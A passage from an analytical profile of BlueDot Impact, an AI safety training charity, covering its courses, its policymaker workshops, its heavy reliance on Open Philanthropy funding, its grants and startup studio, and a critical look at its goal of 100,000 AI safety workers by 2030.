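A third participant found the beginning of the course abrupt and worried that some of the approaches were out of date. Others were more positive about how the course had affected them, though one who had become much more motivated to work on AI could not tell how much of the change came from the course and how much from recent events. Erwan's follow-up of the 2022 participants has the same problem.

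Erwan thanked everyone and replied that the team was working hard to improve the course and the systems behind it, but did not respond to particular criticisms. The improvements Erwan listed in 2024 included clearer course narratives, harder exercises before each session and more structured activities during it. Erwan did not mention adding more counter-arguments.

### Training policymakers, and Bernardi's move to policy

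BlueDot also began teaching government officials in 2023. As Britain prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Bernardi described BlueDot's latest project as educating the UK policymakers responsible for regulating AI. By the end of the year, BlueDot had relationships with the Office for AI (the government's AI policy unit) and the new AI Safety Institute. It was also hiring a governance specialist whose duties would include running workshops in Whitehall, where the main government departments are.

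It is unclear how many officials took part in 2023 or whether the training affected their decisions. BlueDot Impact's *Product Manager* (2024), another job advertisement, announced plans to expand the workshops. In August 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), a collection of readings, appeared on the NHS Learning Hub, a training site for British health workers. Its introduction acknowledges "much uncertainty and debate" about the risks of advanced AI and how to deal with them, which is a useful warning for officials, who may have to write national rules after a short course.

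Bernardi soon moved into policy himself. According to his profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, he took part in GovAI's 2024 Winter Fellowship and co-wrote a paper there on how society can adapt to advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact record* (2026), an automated fact-check, quotes a source that describes the fellowship as "a temporary break" from BlueDot, after which he decided to move to policy work permanently. He was looking for new work from April 2024. The exact date he left is unconfirmed. BlueDot's list of its five team members that June includes Erwan and Saunter but not Bernardi. By the time The Human Podcast interviewed him that October for *A Safe Future Requires AI Governance & Education*, he was BlueDot's "former AI Safety Lead".

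None of these sources mentions a disagreement with Erwan. Bernardi has since worked as an independent researcher and written about AI companions for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. BlueDot's audio series still includes his *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, in which he argues that safeguards on AI models will not be enough and that society must also learn to detect misuse, defend against it and limit the damage.

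Saunter stayed longer, and in 2024 he wrote guides to biosecurity careers and projects. He called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders in *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (Saunter, 2025), which BlueDot published that October. His automated Happenstance profile, *Will Saunter*, still listed him as a co-founder at BlueDot in May 2026, though it may have been out of date.

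## Erwan as CEO: funding, growth and public views

In August 2026 Erwan referred to "my spending as CEO" in BlueDot Impact's *Act in BlueDot’s best interest*, a post on how staff use the organisation's money. When Erwan became CEO is unconfirmed. Hear This Idea introduced them only as a co-founder in November 2022, so they may have taken the title at any point between then and August 2026.

### Growth since 2022

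BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These add up to 4,800, which is consistent with the total of about 5,000 it gave in a 2025 job advertisement. The total had passed 10,000 by late 2026. Unless the true figure is well above 10,000, BlueDot trained fewer people a year in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, even though it was now starting new courses every month.

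"Trained" may also be an overstatement, since BlueDot uses the same total for everyone who has "taken" a course. The courses take about as long as the summer 2021 round. BlueDot lists courses of 25 to 30 hours. People can take most of them over five weeks or in five intensive days, in groups of about eight.

Also according to the 2025 advertisement, about 1,000 graduates, or one in five, were in "high-impact jobs". That is well below the 36 per cent in Erwan's follow-up of the 2022 alignment course, but the two figures are hard to compare because the later one includes biosecurity graduates and many recent graduates who had had little time to change jobs. For 2025, BlueDot planned to place another 1,000 people, raise $30 million and bring AI safety education "to millions". It raised $25 million that year.

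BlueDot's staff grew later than its courses did. It had five people in June 2024 and still had five in the autumn of 2025. After it received the $25 million, *Head of Talent at BlueDot Impact*, an advertisement by the recruiter Jack & Jill, described a plan to grow from eight people to more than 25. BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It now has 20 staff, most of them in London and San Francisco, and plans to have 50 within a year.

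### Reliance on one funder

Until late 2025 nearly all of BlueDot's known money came from Open Philanthropy, which then renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its grants were:

- June 2022: reportedly about $2.0 million, though the amount is unconfirmed
- Mid-2023: £300,000 (about $389,000), according to Open Philanthropy
- August 2024: £3,867,018 (about $5.0 million) over two years, in the figures Open Philanthropy first published
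- 2025: $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends

A reported later cut to the 2024 grant is unconfirmed, and BlueDot still records $5 million raised that year.

The last three grants total $31.0 million, and including the first would bring the total to about $33.0 million. In autumn 2025 BlueDot said it had raised $34 million since 2022. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied at least 91 per cent of this, and probably about 97 per cent. If Open Philanthropy had lost confidence in BlueDot, Erwan would have had almost no other funders to turn to. But the last two grants were for general support over several years, which left him free to change what BlueDot did.

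Open Philanthropy changed how it described what it was funding as its grants to BlueDot grew. In 2023 and 2024 it described BlueDot as an organisation that ran online courses to help people have more impact in their careers. The 2025 grant, 66 times the size of the 2023 grant, was for building "the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI".

BlueDot now reports having raised $71 million, about $37 million more than in autumn 2025. It does not name the donors, and the source of the extra money is unconfirmed. If all of it came from new donors, the share from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has fallen to a little under half, but if Coefficient Giving provided it, BlueDot is as dependent on that funder as before.

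### From courses to grants and new organisations

BlueDot's founders set it up to concentrate on courses, but only seven of the 20 posts on its current staff list are in the courses team. Nine are in teams for grants and special projects, in-person programmes, and "talent investing". The other four are the CEO, a co-founder and two operations staff.

The grants began in 2025, when a staff member noticed that people in BlueDot's community often needed a small amount of money quickly. The first 77 rapid grants came to just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most went to course participants and facilitators for computing power to test AI models, train small ones or repeat published safety research. In spring 2026 BlueDot Impact widened the scheme to include events and community building, raised the maximum to $10,000 and aimed to decide within about five working days. It also aimed to triple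 the $50,000, according to the announcement's title as listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026). By August the total was over $1 million.

A second scheme pays people while they change careers, and had given out more than $2.5 million by August. BlueDot's total for all grants is now $12.6 million, so either these two schemes grew very fast in the autumn or most of the money went through other programmes. The totals show how quickly BlueDot can give money away, but someone would have to trace the recipients, as Erwan traced the 2022 participants, to find out whether it was well spent.

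BlueDot also began recruiting people to start organisations. It described this "startup studio" in an unsigned, undated post, so it is unclear whether Erwan wrote it. The post probably dates from late October or November 2025, because it mentions a $25 billion commitment that the OpenAI Foundation announced that October and still uses the name Open Philanthropy.

BlueDot Impact launched a course on AGI strategy alongside a $1 million fund, as one of two experiments it was running. The course attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures, and BlueDot invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks" to work on their ideas. In two months, BlueDot gave out $130,000 for a tool to price AI risks for insurers and for work on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

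The first experiment suited founders who arrived with an idea in their own area of expertise. In the second, BlueDot chose the problem itself, studied it in depth and then looked for experienced entrepreneurs to solve it. It started with protective equipment for pandemics and interviewed more than 50 experts on the subject in three weeks.

The case for stockpiling this equipment starts from a scenario in which someone releases ten pathogens that each spread as easily as COVID-19 did and kill a fifth of the people they infect. Governments order a lockdown, but people can stay at home only while food, water and power keep arriving. The workers who supply these will stop going to work if they expect to catch the disease and infect their families. Supplies then fail, people go out, and perhaps 30 per cent or more of the population dies.

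BlueDot estimated that the United States had enough N95 masks to protect its healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for critical workers in other industries. It favoured reusable rubber respirators, which protect better, need a new filter only every 6 to 12 months and cost less over a long pandemic. Fewer than ten people were working on the problem full-time.

The scenario is extreme, and BlueDot put a question mark after its own death estimate. But the argument for the respirators doesn't depend on most of the detail. A single pathogen that dangerous could also keep essential workers at home, and respirators work even before anyone has identified the disease. Paying for them is the harder part. BlueDot thought a stockpile for North America could cost between $1 billion and $20 billion, at least 29 times everything it had raised. It hoped the money would come from some mix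 of government purchases, philanthropy and a company selling pandemic insurance to critical industries, and thought philanthropy was the most likely source. It is unconfirmed whether the studio found a founder for the project.

### The target of 100,000 people

In the same post, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". It did not explain how it arrived at 100,000.

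To grow from 2,000 people at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2030, the field would have to more than double every year, growing by about 119 per cent annually. It would have about 4,400 people at the end of 2026, 9,600 at the end of 2027, 20,900 at the end of 2028 and 45,700 at the end of 2029. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the required rate rises to 166 per cent.

The first year's increase of 2,400 newcomers is conceivable, but the last year would require 54,000. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, forecasts 2,000 to 2,500 graduates from technical research fellowships in 2026 and guesses that policy fellowships will add several hundred more. If 80 per cent of them stayed in the field, which the review treats as optimistic, they would supply 2,000 or more of the newcomers required in the first year.

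Somebody also has to employ and supervise that many people once they are trained. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations could not take on more junior researchers even when they had the money, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the work drops. Employers therefore choose people who need almost no supervision, so beginners have trouble getting the experience that would make them employable.

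Growth at BlueDot's target rate would make this much worse. If every recruit were new to the work and nobody left, more than half the field would have less than a year's experience at the end of each year, and only about a fifth would have more than two years. The organisations MATS interviewed also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, which covers most of the period before the deadline.

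Recruiting experienced people from other fields is the obvious way around the shortage, and BlueDot's own research supports it. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact spoke to managers in research, policy and communications. The managers had most trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. They would accept a strong record from outside the field in place of years in AI safety. BlueDot concluded that capable newcomers mainly lack context and recommended its own AGI strategy course, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

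An 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders of organisations working on AGI gives some outside support for that conclusion. BlueDot's courses came first among the training programmes that several of them recommended (80,000 Hours, *Survey results*). Several respondents also thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI to be hired, except for technical research (80,000 Hours, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*).

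Many experienced people are already applying, though, and employers are not hiring them quickly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to enter the field, who had an average of 15 years' experience. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, yet posts across the field stayed empty for months, which a shortage of interested people cannot explain. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals interviewed came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so the sample probably contains too many people with a grievance. Some employers also found that candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials.

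Erwan's podcast interview with Milos Borenovic suggests what BlueDot's courses can add for an experienced professional. Borenovic had a doctorate in electrical engineering and had run a financial technology company. He took BlueDot's alignment and governance courses in 2024, then tried to contribute on his own with a blog and a website on AI risks. Someone he met with BlueDot's help introduced him to an investor, who introduced him to Lucid Computing, which is building ways to verify which AI models run on which chips. He is now its chief product officer. He called the courses his "entrance door" to the field, but the introductions seem to have mattered at least as much as the readings. BlueDot chose him as a success, so his experience may not be typical.

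New organisations would help with the shortage of jobs, which is the best argument for the startup studio. But filling the gap of 98,000 jobs would take nearly 2,000 organisations of 50 people, the upper end of the size BlueDot reported among the employers it surveyed. Each would need a leader and someone experienced to run its operations, and *Talent Constraints* lists senior operations staff among the hardest people to find. AI companies and governments could provide some of the jobs, but hardly most of them by 2030. BlueDot has good evidence that AI safety needs more capable people, but it has given none that the field could use 100,000 by then.

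### Erwan's views on founders and trust

Erwan also mentors at MATS. On their MATS page, Erwan offers to help fellows in the San Francisco Bay Area found an AI safety or security company or start an ambitious field-building project. A fellow who wants to found a company first works out how AI could cause harm, then picks one threat and looks for a way to reduce it that suits their skills. By the end, the fellow should have a strategy they can use to recruit co-founders and raise money. Erwan allows one or two weeks for choosing the project and the rest for carrying it out.

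For field-building, Erwan suggests persuading one valuable group to commit fully to AI safety, such as elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads or product managers at fast-growing start-ups. This resembles Erwan's earlier advice to student organisers on the EA Forum. They also suggest workshops for policymakers, and speeding up the growth of a neglected area such as gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could slowly lose control of society as AI takes over their roles.

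Erwan is open to fellows from almost any background but wants people who are "intense", communicate clearly and will work very hard. Such people may need less supervision, so selecting for them is a sensible response to the shortage of mentors, but it also limits how many people the approach can bring in.

Since 2024, BlueDot's whole policy on business expenses has been "Act in BlueDot's best interest", an idea Erwan took from Netflix. Staff can spend any amount without approval. When asked for an event's budget, Erwan replies with the current bank balance. A new head of growth spent more than $100,000 on YouTube sponsorships within weeks of joining.

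Erwan mainly argues that controlling staff spending costs more than it saves. BlueDot values each person's time at $10 a minute, so spending three minutes filing the receipt for a $5 coffee raises its cost to $35. Approval rules also slow down managers and discourage staff from proposing anything expensive. Erwan offers their own frugality as a warning. They spent their evenings and weekends in 2021 building a campervan to avoid paying rent, and now consider it a huge waste of time.

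Under the policy, tax and charity law still require some receipts, and commuting and wellbeing have separate allowances with yearly caps. Leadership and the operations team review spending afterwards, and the board sees Erwan's own spending. Erwan expects some bad decisions and thinks the policy would do more harm than good in most organisations, because it depends on staff with good judgement who criticise one another quickly.

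Their examples show that the policy lets people act fast, and both grant schemes grew out of it. But Erwan gives no example of a purchase that went wrong, and one would help other charities judge the policy's drawbacks. Reviewing decisions afterwards will also become harder if BlueDot grows from 20 people to 50, because more staff will be new and won't know Erwan well.

### Podcasts and the future of AI

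Erwan hosts *BlueDot Stories*, a podcast about how people came to work on AI. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast BlueDot Stories* lists six episodes from December 2025 to March 2026. The guests include the founder of a pet resort chain who now trains people for AI policy in Europe, and two former bank analysts whose insurance start-up went through BlueDot's incubator. In BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, Erwan talks to Ryan Kidd of MATS, who argues that the AI safety field undervalues founders and needs more people who can combine technical knowledge with operations and strategy.

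Erwan mostly asks questions on the show, but they gave some opinions in the interview with Borenovic, BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*. Erwan agreed that a small number of people should not decide the future of AI for everyone else. They said that companies are heading towards systems that surpass people at everything, and that "it's plausible that very few people actually want this outcome". Erwan wanted to involve more of the public in the decision.

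Erwan's other worry was cultural. Welsh is their first language, and for about five years they had wondered whether any children they had would be able to speak it. Cultures were already becoming more alike as more people spoke only English. Erwan feared that if people held most of their conversations with ChatGPT, they might all come to speak and think like it. Erwan presented this as an instinct, without offering evidence.

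A longer statement of Erwan's views is harder to date. BlueDot's website links to "Our CEO's story", a recording of 2 hours and 39 minutes about how BlueDot started, why talent is the bottleneck for AI safety and what it is like to work there. It is far longer than any listed *BlueDot Stories* episode, none of which runs much over an hour. It may be the 2022 Hear This Idea interview, which is two minutes longer and also covers BlueDot's beginnings and shortages of talent, but this is unconfirmed. The programme notes for that interview list talent gaps in effective altruism, not AI safety, and include nothing about working at BlueDot. Erwan's claim about the bottleneck could therefore be from 2022 or much more recent. BlueDot still recommended the recording to new readers in 2026.
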